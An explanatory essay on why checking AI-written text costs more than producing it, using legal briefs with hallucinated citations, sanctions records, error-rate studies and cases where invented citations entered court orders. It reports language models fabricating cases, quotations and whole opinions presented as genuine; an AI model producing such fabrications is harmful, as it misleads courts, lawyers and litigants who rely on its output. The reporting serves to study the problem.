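# Checking AI output when it is cheap to produce and costly to verify

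## Why does checking AI output cost more than producing it?

Large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT, write fluent documents in seconds. Some of the statements in those documents are false, and the false ones usually read just like the true ones. Verification means telling them apart. Courts, scientific journals and newsrooms have always done some of it, but the effort required to write a document used to help them. Ma (2026) argues in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* that a plausible scientific paper once took so much expertise and time that the effort itself worked as a rough filter. AI has removed much of that effort, while the effort needed for checking has fallen far less.

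Suppose a lawyer asks a language model for a brief (the written argument that a party files with a court) and a few minutes later has a draft with 60 citations to earlier decisions. A legal citation gives the name, volume and page of a decision so that a reader can find it. By citing the decision the lawyer also assures the court that it supports the point at issue, and American professional rules, as Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, explains, oblige the lawyer to verify this before filing. For each of the 60 citations, a checker therefore has to:

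1. confirm that the decision exists, and that its name matches the volume and page;
2. find the cited page and compare any quotation with the original words;
3. read enough of the decision to judge whether it supports the claim.

A fabricated citation refers to a case that does not exist, while a misrepresented citation refers to a real case that does not say what the brief claims. Verma reproduces a misrepresented citation from an actual filing. The filing gives the correct volume and page for *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, a real case, but the sentence it puts in quotation marks appears nowhere in the opinion. A checker who stopped after step 1 would have passed it.

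An item is the unit that a person checks, here one citation. Its verification cost is the time or money needed to find out whether it is correct. The error rate is the share of items that are wrong before anyone checks, and the detection rate is the chance that a checker who examines a wrong item notices the error. The escape rate is the share of errors that remain after all checking. If 6 of the brief's 60 citations are wrong, the error rate is 10%. A lawyer who checks a random half of the citations with a detection rate of 80% will on average examine three of the six wrong ones and catch 2.4. The other 3.6 go to the court, so the escape rate is 60%.

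### What checking costs, by machine and by hand

In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the cost of producing misleading news articles and the cost of fact-checking them. They asked seven language models for such articles on 60 topics and had an AI agent with web search check the results. The costs below are averages per article.

| Model that wrote the article | Writing (US cents) | Checking (US cents) | Ratio |
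|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 0.13 | 21.60 | 169 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 0.14 | 20.67 | 147 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.24 | 16.87 | 13.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.34 | 15.48 | 3.6 |
| All seven models | 1.45 | 17.86 | 12.4 |

The cost of checking ranges only from about 15 to 22 cents, while the cost of writing varies more than thirtyfold. The ratio of 169 therefore mostly reflects the low price of the cheapest writer, and 12 is a fairer summary. Web searches make up about two-thirds of the checking cost, so cheaper language models alone would not close the gap. The dollar figures are rough because Huang and colleagues used a commercial list price for the searches and estimated the model's share from the length of its transcripts. The articles were also deliberate misinformation, and an honest draft with a few errors might cost more or less to check.

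Human checking costs much more. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, hired three professional annotators in Japan to check 1,952 claims from AI answers to questions about rumours on social media. For each claim, an annotator read the question and the full answer, went through up to ten web pages that the researchers had already collected, and recorded a verdict and the passage supporting it. The 5,856 checks took 294 hours, or three minutes each, and cost $2.50 apiece. One human check of one claim cost about fourteen times as much as the VEX-Bench agent's check of a whole article, although the comparison is loose because the material differed. The average answer contained 11.3 claims, so one person would need about 34 minutes to check it.

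Most real checking probably takes longer than three minutes. The annotators did not have to search for their sources, and the researchers had left out PDF files because reading dozens of pages would have made the work too expensive. Even so, 29% of the claims in the final dataset remained unsettled after the annotators had spent time checking them against the pages.

Measured times for legal citations are harder to find. Above the Law's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii* guesses that if an AI system produces research with 25 citations, confirming that each case exists and supports the stated point could take eight hours or more. That is about 19 minutes per citation. Checking the 60-citation brief would take 19 hours at that rate, or three hours at Niwa and colleagues' three minutes per citation. The lower figure looks too optimistic for court opinions, which are long and have to be found first. The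 higher one depends on every citation needing a proper reading, but many citations in a brief support routine points that an experienced lawyer already knows.

### Why the gap varies

How hard output is to check depends mostly on whether the checker can look something up or has to judge what it means. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) sort the citation errors they found in court filings into five kinds: cases that do not exist, case names that do not match the cited volume and page, wrong page numbers, altered quotations, and real cases that do not support the claim. A database lookup can expose the first two kinds, as the same researchers point out in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* Catching the other three requires the text of the opinion.

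Software can quickly check whether a cited source exists. For LawNext's *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI* (2025), a journalist gave a commercial tool the filing from *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that made invented citations notorious. The tool flagged all the invented cases in about 50 seconds. *HalluCiteChecker* (2026) describes software that looks for non-existent references in scientific papers and takes at most 35 seconds per paper.

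Even a lookup is only quick when it succeeds. Step 1 is over if the database returns the case, but if it returns nothing, the case may be fabricated or just missing from the database. Liu and colleagues searched CourtListener, a free collection of American court opinions, and got no result for 132 correct citations in their test set. A checker who gets no result has to keep searching elsewhere, with no obvious point at which to stop. Commercial databases are missing fewer cases, but Liu and colleagues note that providers routinely bill up to $100 per query. In Canada, where a free public database covers every jurisdiction, one court described the same check as a simple search.

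Judging whether a source supports a claim is slow for a different reason. Legal arguments often proceed by analogy, and Verma observes that two passages can discuss the same doctrine while supporting different propositions, so a page that uses all the right words may still not support the sentence in the brief. Ma describes the equivalent problem in scientific papers, where an author flattens a network of claims, evidence and assumptions into prose. To check a claim, the reader must find the evidence for it, work out the unstated assumptions, and decide whether the evidence supports the claim. If an AI system wrote the prose, there may never have been such a network to recover. Checking is laborious for software too: the best-performing agent on Liu and colleagues' own framework took an average of 15.3 steps, such as searching a database or reading part of an opinion, to check excerpts that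 typically contained two case citations.

Two American courts have made statements about checking that seem to conflict, but both are right because they concern different steps. *Cite Checking to Find Hallucinated Cases Deemed Insufficient* (Berman, 2026) quotes a federal appeals court saying in March 2026 that checking citations and quotations is "easier now than ever", because lawyers can submit entire briefs to a commercial service. That statement concerns steps 1 and 2. Weeks later, an Oregon court warned lawyers against replacing reflection with automation, a warning that applies to step 3. Some kinds of output, most clearly formal mathematical proofs, have no slow step because a computer can check them.

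Length matters as well. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, treats a piece of work as *E* separate decisions and assumes that a person has to inspect at least some fixed share of them, so that

verification effort ≥ *c* × *E*,

where *c* is a constant that depends on how far the person trusts the AI system. A better system lowers *c*, but twice the output still means twice the checking. This is more an assumption than a finding (Liang calls the arithmetic "essentially bookkeeping"), and it fails where automated tests or proofs can replace inspection. It does explain why a lower error rate need not reduce the work. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT, and the newer models put more citations into each document. They also chose more obscure ones. The cases that GPT-3.5 cited were mostly landmarks, with a median of more than 500 citations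 each from other sources, while for one version of GPT-4o the median was 105. A lawyer may recognise a landmark case on sight, but has to look up the rest.

### Who does the checking

The person who saves time by using AI is often not the person who spends time checking. Liu and colleagues point out that when the lawyer in the example files the brief unread, the work of checking passes to opposing counsel, law clerks and judges. Ma notes that an author structures an argument once, but every reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct it. If the opposing lawyer and the judge's clerk each spend three minutes on each of the 60 citations, a few minutes of drafting have taken up six hours of other people's time. Neither can safely rely on the other's work, because they serve different sides of the process.

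Readers who don't have to check tend to limit how much they check. Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication*, interviewed 12 peer reviewers in computer science, who treated citations as a low priority and checked only some of them. The number of citations facing such reviewers was growing before AI arrived. Papers at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, averaged about 15 citations in the 1980s and more than 80 in 2024.

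People without a lawyer are in the worst position, since they lack the training for step 3 and often the database for step 1. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) examined 153 first-hand accounts, posted on Reddit, of using AI for legal problems. A minority of people compared several models or asked other users before acting, but far more accounts didn't mention any verification. That omission is weak evidence that nobody checked, but the study's conclusion that AI self-help moves the work of verification to "those least equipped to bear it" fits what Liu and colleagues report from the courts.

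### The verification-value paradox

If checking costs this much, AI may save its users less than it seems to. Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that for lawyers the net saving will often be negligible. Austin (2026), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, condenses the argument into a formula with two terms, efficiency gains minus verification costs. That is enough for a lawyer who checks everything and misses nothing. Anyone else needs a third term:

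net value = time saved − checking cost − expected loss from errors that remain

The checking cost is the number of items checked × the cost of verifying each one. The expected loss is the number of items × the error rate × the escape rate × the loss from one escaped error.

The dispute can depend entirely on how long it takes to check each citation. Above the Law's guess is based on an AI system that replaces ten hours of research and returns 25 citations. At that rate, the system would replace 24 hours of research for the 60-citation brief. If checking takes three minutes per citation, the lawyer spends three hours checking and saves 21. At 19 minutes per citation, checking takes 19 hours and the lawyer saves only five. At 24 minutes, the lawyer saves no time, even before counting any loss from missed errors.

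A lawyer who skips the checks can still lose the time saved. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, 6.57% of the citations produced by GPT-5.1 (a late-2025 model) were fabricated or had the wrong case name, which would be about four in a brief with 60 citations. Without checking, all four would stay in the brief. If each error cost the lawyer the value of six hours' work, together they would cancel out the 24 hours saved, and a court fine for a single invented case can exceed the value of six hours' work.

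In a later commentary, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI*, Yuvaraj (2025) goes further than the formula and hypothesizes that any increase in efficiency will bring a correspondingly greater cost of verification. Yuvaraj reasons that the more people trust AI, the more its mistakes cost clients, and the more important checking becomes. This is a good argument that the formula's loss term grows, but a weaker one that checking costs keep pace with savings, because a model that drafts the same 60 citations in half the time leaves the lawyer with exactly as much to check as before. The hypothesis rests mostly on another premise, that a lawyer's duties of honesty require exhaustive checking of whatever an AI system produces.

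A legal practitioner's reply on the Canadian law site Slaw, *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox*, objects that the paper has no fresh data and no time-motion analysis (a study that times each step of a job). The practitioner also argues that the balance differs by task, so a tool that is useless for research can still be worth using elsewhere in a file, and adds that lawyers verify everything anyway, including memos from junior colleagues. If the lawyer would have checked a junior's 60 citations too, only the extra checking that AI causes belongs in the formula. A reader with more than three decades in practice commented below the article that this extra checking can be large, because conventional research turns up real cases and lawyers don't have to spend an afternoon establishing that a case doesn't exist. The objection about data is correct, but the Slaw reply offers no timings either.

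A trial could settle most of this. Researchers would give lawyers the same set of tasks, randomly assign who may use AI, and log the time spent on each citation, with separate entries for checking that the source exists, that the quotation is accurate, and that the source supports the claim. Independent reviewers would then recheck every citation in both groups to count the remaining errors. The group without AI needs this recheck too, because Liu and colleagues' agent found more than ten citation mistakes in briefs that lawyers had filed before language models were in use. Researchers would also have to report results separately for each task, because an average over research, contract drafting and document review would not answer Slaw's main objection.

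Researchers in other fields have already done parts of such a study. For *Attributable by Construction* (2026), three annotators compared AI-generated claims with their cited evidence, while the software timed each item from when it appeared on screen until the annotator submitted a verdict. *Efficacy of AI RAG Tools for Complex Information Extraction* (2025) comes closer to the comparison that lawyers need. Its annotators answered questions about banks' public disclosures with and without AI. Simple use of the tool cut the time per question by 90%, and interactive use cut it by 70%. But those times cover only a first attempt. The team that had originally compiled the answers reported spending significantly longer on each question, partly on several levels of review, and the dispute is over how much time that review takes.

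A lawyer could not tell from timings alone which of the 60 citations to check. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out that Opinion 512, the American Bar Association's guidance on AI, allows less verification where earlier testing gives a reasonable basis for relying on a tool. A lawyer who does not know how often the tool fails at the task at hand has no such basis, and must either check everything or accept the risk. The failure rates would also need regular updating, because an AI model's behaviour can change even when its version name stays the same.

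## What does the record of court sanctions show?

Judges explain their decisions in writing, so the courts have an unusually detailed public record of AI errors that nobody caught before filing. It begins with *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline in New York. The claimant's lawyers had limited access to federal decisions through their research subscription, and they used ChatGPT to help oppose the airline's motion to dismiss. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, their brief cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the other side and the court questioned the citations, the lawyers stood by them and filed purported copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. On 22 June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 sanction, or penalty for misconduct, on the two lawyers and their firm, partly because the lawyers had defended the invented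 cases instead of correcting the record. He also ordered them to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion.

Castel attached one of the invented opinions to the ruling, with a watermark saying that it should not be cited. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Westlaw and Lexis, the two main commercial databases of American law, at first included the full text and added links to its citations, which led to other fake cases. Both companies removed the text within days. Until then, a lawyer who searched for the invented case could have found what looked like confirmation that it was real.

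### What the database counts

Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and researcher at the business school HEC Paris, began a public list of such cases in April 2025. It covers decisions in which a court or tribunal found, or at least implied, that a party relied on material invented by AI. An opponent's accusation is not enough, and Charlotin tries to track only false citations that seem to come from AI. He makes exceptions for some decisions in which nobody confirmed the alleged use of AI, which he describes as a judgment call.

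In a January 2026 snapshot of the list, the 50 latest entries cover decisions from 9 to 23 January. For 44 of them, Charlotin entered only "Implied" in the column for the AI tool, so direct proof that a particular system wrote the text is rare. Fabricated cases appear in 47 decisions, and the other three involve false quotations. Misrepresented cases appear in 16, but always alongside a fabricated case or a false quotation, so the list consists mainly of the errors that are easiest to confirm.

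How cases reach the list probably strengthens this tendency. Slashdot's *'AI Slop' in Court Filings* describes lawyers who help Charlotin by setting alerts for phrases such as "fabricated cases" and "nonexistent cases". A judge who writes only that a cited decision does not support the argument uses neither phrase, and judges wrote this long before language models existed.

The list also has gaps, which vary by court. Westlaw and Lexis now print a warning above decisions that discuss invented citations, which provides two more counts of these decisions in the United States. The UNC Law Library compared both counts with the list in early June 2026.

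| Count of American decisions | Federal courts | State and territorial courts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlotin | about 720 | about 340 | 1,058 |
| Lexis | 673 | 216 | 889 |
| Westlaw | 645 | 152 | 797 |

The counts are close for federal courts, but the highest count for state courts is more than twice the lowest. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) points out that state courts receive the vast majority of American cases, but only the federal courts have a single system that holds their filings. Hicks works for the Free Law Project, the non-profit behind CourtListener. If state courts handle most cases but account for only a third of Charlotin's American entries, either lawyers make these errors much more often in federal court or, more plausibly, many state decisions never reach the list.

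### Are invented citations becoming rarer?

Charlotin's list of AI hallucination cases grew from 116 in late May 2025 (Willison, 2025, *AI Hallucination Cases*) to 712 by 29 December. About 90% of the 712 were from that year, and Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported that Charlotin was adding five or six a day. The total reached 1,455 on 17 May 2026. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) put it at 2,334 on 23 November.

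A running total can only go up, so quarterly counts are more informative. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third, and 117 for the fourth, with more than half of that quarter gone. At that pace, the fourth quarter would end at about 200 cases, less than half the first quarter's count.

The counts for recent quarters are probably incomplete, though. The four figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 of the 2,334 cases for the years before 2026, assuming that the quarters go by the date of the decision. The list held only 712 cases in late December 2025, so Charlotin must have added about 232 older decisions after that, a quarter of the 944. The count for the first quarter of 2026 has also risen. In May, Charlotin said in Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* that the list had levelled off at 350 to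 400 decisions a quarter, but the first quarter now stands at 462, which is 16% to 32% higher. If the third-quarter count rises by as much, it will reach 434 to 496, and the decline from the second quarter may disappear.

Late additions are less likely to explain the whole drop in the fourth quarter. At the second quarter's pace, the list would have had about 258 decisions by 23 November. It had 117, so more than half would have to be missing. That is possible, because the latest weeks are always the least complete, but it is a large share. Some real decline this autumn seems likely, and its size will be clearer in the spring.

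British figures suggest the opposite. The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a tracker of confirmed and suspected cases in the United Kingdom. The count rose from 76 on 3 September, in Lee (2026), *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*, to 100 on 28 October, in Lee (2026), *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*. Twenty-four additions in eight weeks is fast for a list of that size. But this is also a running total, so some of the additions may be older decisions that Lee had only just found.

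Even a complete count would not show how often AI invents citations, because several things have to happen before a case enters the list:

recorded decisions = AI-assisted filings × share that contain invented material × share of those that someone catches × share of those that a judge writes about × share of those that Charlotin finds

The number of AI-assisted filings is almost certainly growing. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports that Stanford researchers found signs of AI use in more than a third of this year's civil suits, excluding debt collection cases, in two California counties. If recorded decisions are falling despite this growth, a drop in at least one of the other factors must be outweighing it.

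Charlotin thinks the change is mainly in the share of filings with invented material, and credits better models and tools. For example, Hicks describes how an AI assistant can now connect to CourtListener and look up cases. The count would change in the same way if lawyers were more careful, or if judges no longer bothered to write about the problem. In July 2025 a federal judge in Texas complained that the court had "scant resources to spare" for finding false citations, let alone for surveying the case law about them. The count also depends on the stamina of Charlotin, who told Bloomberg Government in December that keeping up the list was "starting to feel a bit too much".

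### Two readings of the trend

Charlotin told Robert that there are not "that many cases, all things considered". His judgment is more credible because he also offers an AI tool that checks references, which gives him little commercial reason to play the problem down, but it concerns only recorded cases. Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) likewise describes the 719 cases then on the list as a tiny fraction of American litigation, though it adds that courts may miss others. The UNC Law Library draws the opposite lesson from the same record, calling it chilling that we see only the instances in which someone got caught and a court reported it.

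Liu and colleagues at Princeton, whose drafting experiment appeared in the previous section, dispute that better models will solve the problem. They tested eight models, each of which had been the default in the free version of ChatGPT, using prompts modelled on court filings in which judges had found invented citations. They looked up all of the more than 8,000 citations the models produced in CourtListener and Westlaw, and counted invented and misnamed ones as hallucinated. The table applies three of the resulting hallucination rates to the brief with 60 citations. Its last column gives the chance of at least one hallucinated citation, 1 − (1 − *p*)⁶⁰, where *p* is the rate, assuming that errors are independent.

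| Model | Hallucinated citations | Expected in a 60-citation brief | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 25% | 15 | almost 100% |
| GPT-4o, best release (August 2024) | 1.23% | 0.7 | 52% |
| GPT-5.1 (late 2025) | 6.57% | 3.9 | 98% |

The rise from 1.23% to 6.57% is too large to put down to chance (*p* = 0.001 in the researchers' test), so newer models were not steadily better. Even the best model would have left an invented or misnamed citation in about half of such briefs. Errors tend to cluster, which would lower that figure somewhat, but one invented case is enough for a sanction. The error rate per citation would have to fall below 0.09% for a brief to have less than a 5% chance of containing such an error. A large drop in that rate can therefore reduce the number of lawyers sanctioned only modestly.

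Liu and colleagues' evidence from the courts is weaker than their experiment. They combined their own search with Charlotin's data, found more than 1,000 filings with hallucinated citations, and argue that the number is growing steadily. But their graph shows a cumulative total, which would have kept rising even if the problem had been shrinking. The Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, also wrote that the problem "shows no sign of abating", citing 239 American cases in Charlotin's list that involved lawyers, but it was writing in February, before the quarterly decline began.

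The two readings conflict less than they seem, because they mostly cover different periods. OpenAI has since replaced all eight of the models. A court decision can follow the filing by months, so briefs written with GPT-5.1 would have reached judges mainly in the first half of 2026, when the quarterly counts peaked. A rate that rose in late 2025 and fell with later models would fit both sets of evidence. Running the same 92 prompts through current models would quickly test Charlotin's explanation, without relying on the factors in the formula that depend on judges and on Charlotin's searches.

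### Subtler errors

Fewer invented cases do not necessarily mean fewer errors. A Law.com report of 16 November 2026, linked by Robert, suggests that subtler errors may be replacing fake citations. In January, Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Filings Show Lawyers Must Do More Than Check Citations* (2026) had already described a growing number of polished filings whose cases all exist but whose reasoning suggests that no lawyer engaged with the research. In February, the Fifth Circuit observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law (quoted in Calvert, *A Ceaseless Struggle*, 2026).

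Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, in which a court in Delaware ruled on 13 November. A lawyer had removed the quotation marks around invented quotations but left the false legal propositions in place. This correction made the brief harder to check, because finding the error now required reading the opinion instead of searching it for the quoted words.

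Harvey, a company that sells AI to lawyers, ran the newest systematic test for errors of this kind. It examined AI-written briefs using case law from CourtListener and federal court records. According to Hicks's summary, briefs by even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions that a court had since set aside. A citator (a service that tracks whether later courts have overturned a case) can catch the last of these errors, but a checker has to know the client's case to notice a needless concession.

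This evidence doesn't show that subtler errors have become more frequent. The Princeton experiment deliberately excluded them, and Charlotin's list seldom includes them when they are the only errors. They may just make up a larger share of the remaining errors as models stop inventing cases. Either way, quick lookups will catch a smaller share of the errors.

### Error rates of legal research tools

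Lawyers who pay for a specialised tool face the same problem. These tools usually retrieve documents from a legal database and have a language model write an answer from them, a design called retrieval-augmented generation. Several companies advertised that this eliminated hallucinations. Magesh and colleagues tested the claim in a 2025 article, *Hallucination Free?*, and the UNC Law Library reports that they found hallucination rates of 17% to 33%. Pfefferkorn explains in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that the products came from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw.

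These percentages are much higher than GPT-5.1's 6.57%, but the two can't be compared directly. Magesh and colleagues counted answers, and an answer could fail because it was wrong or because it relied on a real source that did not support it. The Princeton rate is based on citations and covers only invented and misnamed cases. A research tool could therefore have a higher rate than GPT-5.1 and still invent fewer cases.

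Evidence since then is thinner. beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) describes Charlotin's comparison of the companies' past and current promises, which found that most had overclaimed and later backtracked, at least implicitly. Charlotin's list also includes a January 2026 decision in which a lawyer had cited a non-existent Wisconsin case after relying on Bloomberg Law, another commercial service. The court found the mistake inadvertent and refused to impose sanctions. The case shows that a lawyer can use a reputable source in good faith and still file an invented citation, but one case is not enough to estimate how often this happens.

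### Who gets caught

Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, analysed 114 cases from Charlotin's list in which American lawyers had filed material with suspected or proven AI errors. The cases date from June 2023 to early October 2025 and involved 129 firms and government offices. Half of these were lawyers practising alone and another 39.5% were firms with 2 to 25 lawyers, so 90% were small practices. The lawyers represented the plaintiff in 56% of the cases and the defendant in 31%. Only 34 cases named the AI tool, most often ChatGPT (18 cases), then Westlaw's AI products (six).

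The figure of 90% describes only the lawyers who got caught. Working out a small firm's risk of making such an error would require the number of AI-assisted briefs that firms of each size file. Pfefferkorn describes the American profession as "dominated by small and solo practices", so they would probably lead the list even if every lawyer were equally careless. Small practices may also make more errors because they have less time, fewer colleagues and poorer access to databases. Pfefferkorn favours this explanation, and the *Mata* lawyers' limited subscription is consistent with it.

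Firm size may also affect whether an error ends up in the record. A large firm has the staff to recheck a filing after a complaint and can correct it by letter before a judge has to rule, so the error may never lead to the kind of decision that Charlotin records. A small practice whose opponent asks for sanctions is more exposed to such a decision. But large firms tend to face well-staffed opponents who check their citations closely, which should make errors easier to catch. The data cannot show which effect is stronger.

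An incident in April 2026 shows that even large law firms submit AI errors to courts. On 9 April, Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the most prestigious American law firms, filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy court. Nine days later, the firm admitted in a letter to the judge, *In re Prince Global Holdings Limited, et al* (2026), that the motion contained inaccurate citations and AI hallucinations, and attached a schedule of corrections. Legal Cheek lists a misquotation of the Bankruptcy Code, wrong descriptions of authorities and a case that did not exist. Sullivan & Cromwell had learned of the errors from Boies Schiller Flexner, another large firm, which was acting for the other side. It then reviewed its other filings in the matter and, according to Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case*, found some clerical mistakes but no further AI errors.

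The motion had asked for some of its relief *ex parte*, meaning without the judge first hearing the other side. The opposing lawyer caught these errors, but may have no chance to look for them in an *ex parte* request before the judge decides.

Lawyers are a minority of those caught. Pfefferkorn's download contained 160 American cases involving people who represented themselves and 114 involving lawyers. In June 2026 the split was still about 60 to 40. Judges treat the two groups differently. Among the 50 entries from January 2026, 16 of the 28 self-represented litigants received a warning, compared with five of the 22 lawyers, a group that includes one prosecutor. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Go Easy on Non-Lawyers’ AI Mistakes* (2026) also found that New York judges were not imposing big fines on people without a lawyer.

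### What the penalties pay for

Press reports focus on large penalties, which are unusual. Of the 50 January decisions, 21 ended in a warning and nine have no listed outcome. Only five ordered someone to pay a fine or costs, and the largest amount listed was $7,000.

The Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, went much further on 13 March 2026 in *Whiting v. City of Athens*. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyers Citing Nonexistent Cases Ordered to Pay Opponents' Attorney Fees* (2026) reproduces the court's complaint that two lawyers had repeatedly misrepresented the record, cited non-existent cases, and cited real cases for propositions those cases did not discuss. The judges counted more than two dozen fake or misrepresented citations, fined the lawyers $15,000 each, and ordered them to pay double costs and their opponents' legal fees for the appeal. LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep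 Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) notes that the court never expressly found that the lawyers had used AI. It held that a lawyer must personally read and verify every citation, however it was produced.

In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a federal judge penalized two lawyers about $110,000 for AI errors. An Oregon woman had sued her two brothers for $12 million over the family winery, and over five months her lawyers filed three briefs containing 15 invented cases and eight invented quotations. After the brothers' lawyers noticed, the lead lawyer removed the false material and filed the argument again. ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors* reports that the judge called this an attempted cover-up. On 12 December 2025 the judge struck the briefs and permanently dismissed the woman's claims, because the evidence suggested that she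 had helped to produce the invented citations.

The financial penalties came to about $110,000:

- The lead lawyer paid a fine of $15,500. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* explains that the judge applied a formula from an earlier Oregon case. A rate of $500 for each invented case and $1,000 for each invented quotation gives exactly this sum.
- The lead lawyer also had to pay $80,000 of the brothers' legal fees.
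- The Oregon lawyer who had lent the out-of-state lead lawyer a local presence owed about $14,000 more in fees. Law360's *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky et al* reports the judge's remark, in March 2026, that this lawyer had "failed to meaningfully participate in the case".

Legal fees account for about 86% of the total, or about $4,100 for each of the 23 errors, but they covered more than the work of finding those errors. The award includes the brothers' briefs on summary judgment (a ruling without a trial), much of which they would have had to write anyway, and their briefs on the sanctions, which they wrote after finding the errors. If the three faulty briefs contained 100 citations, checking all of them at Above the Law's guess of 19 minutes each would have taken about 32 hours. If the fees had paid only for that checking, the brothers' lawyers would have charged almost $3,000 an hour.

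Other large awards are weak evidence of what checking costs for the same reason. In Illinois, a law firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the opposing firm that discovered their fake citations. Bloomberg Government attributes the biggest sums to opposing lawyers who have learned to claim for the time they spend contesting motions with such errors. How long the dispute lasts depends largely on what happens after someone finds the error. In another Oregon case from 2025, a law firm promptly admitted that its brief contained two invented citations and took its own corrective steps. The court accepted these steps and imposed no sanction.

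## How many errors are never caught?

Every decision on Charlotin's list describes an error that somebody noticed and a judge then wrote about. Court decisions alone can't be used to calculate an escape rate, which also depends on the errors nobody noticed. Suppose that opponents and judges have caught 1,000 filings with invented citations, roughly the number that Liu and colleagues collected. The published decisions would look the same whether 5% of such filings escape, leaving about 53 unnoticed in court files, or 95% escape, leaving 19,000.

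Charlotin acknowledges that the list covers only part of a "necessarily wider" set of fake citations. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, pointed out that an error can be missing from the list because Westlaw lacks the ruling, the judge did not mention the error, or nobody noticed it. Only the errors that nobody noticed were never caught, and the record gives no indication of how many there are.

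### Errors that reached judgments

Some errors go unnoticed in one court and are caught only on appeal. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (Court of Appeals of Georgia, 2025), a woman had asked a trial court to reopen a divorce that her husband obtained after notifying her only by a published notice. The husband's lawyer replied with seven citations, none of which seems to lead to a real case. The trial judge refused her request in an order that the same lawyer had apparently drafted, and which cited two of the seven invented cases. The woman pointed them out on appeal. The lawyer ignored the point and filed a brief in which 7 of the 15 citations were to invented cases and another 4 were to real cases that had nothing to do with the argument. On 30 June, the appeal court vacated the order because it could not meaningfully review a ruling based on nonexistent cases.

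*It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says* (Belanger, 2025) describes what is apparently the first known ruling for a party who seemed to rely on citations invented by AI. Overburdened judges often let a lawyer draft the order, so an invented case can pass directly from a brief into a judgment.

The same thing happened in a murder case, the Supreme Court of Georgia's *Payne v. State* (2026). A prosecutor used AI to write briefs opposing a new trial for Hannah Payne, who is serving a life sentence, and to draft the order denying it. The trial court issued the order in September 2025. At oral argument six months later, Chief Justice Nels Peterson questioned the prosecutor about non-existent cases, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported.

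The court first listed nine bad citations in the order. The prosecutor then admitted to 12 more in the trial briefs, and one of those, a case that appears not to exist, was also in the order. The justices found another that was in both the briefs and the order. The order therefore contained at least 11 bad citations, two of which the court's first list had missed. On 5 May 2026 the court vacated the order and told the trial judge not to let either side draft the new order.

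The California Court of Appeal's *In re the Domestic Partnership of Torres Campos and Munoz* (2026) traces an invented case through a whole dispute, in which a man wanted shared custody of a dog that lived with his former partner. A blogger's article on Reddit had cited *Marriage of Twigg*, a California Supreme Court decision that does not exist. From there it travelled as follows:

1. The woman's lawyer, who was also her cousin, cited *Twigg* and a second non-existent case in a letter to the man's lawyer.
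2. The woman cited *Twigg* in a written statement to the court. The man's reply disputed what she said but not the case.
3. After a hearing in September 2024, the man's own lawyer drafted the order against him and included both cases.
4. The court commissioner who had heard the dispute signed it.
5. In 2025 the woman's lawyer cited both cases to the Court of Appeal, which denied the man's first motion to revive his appeal.

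In his second motion, the man finally pointed out that the cases were invented. The woman's lawyer insisted that they were real and supplied more publication details for *Twigg*, which were also fictitious. The lawyer later explained that the citations seemed reliable because they were in the trial court's official record and so "had already been vetted". In *Citation Laundering*, Mixon (2026) uses the title phrase to describe how a fake case gains legitimacy by passing through real documents.

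The Court of Appeal fined the lawyer $5,000 and held that a judge who relies on fictional cases abuses the court's discretion. But it let the order stand because the man's lawyer had drafted it without objecting. In a later addition to the opinion, which the State Bar of California's *Is the Use of AI a Choice?* reprints, the court pointed out a gap in California's standard for judges. The standard seems to require them to verify AI material only when they or their staff use AI, but the court considered it equally important to check draft orders from lawyers who may have used it.

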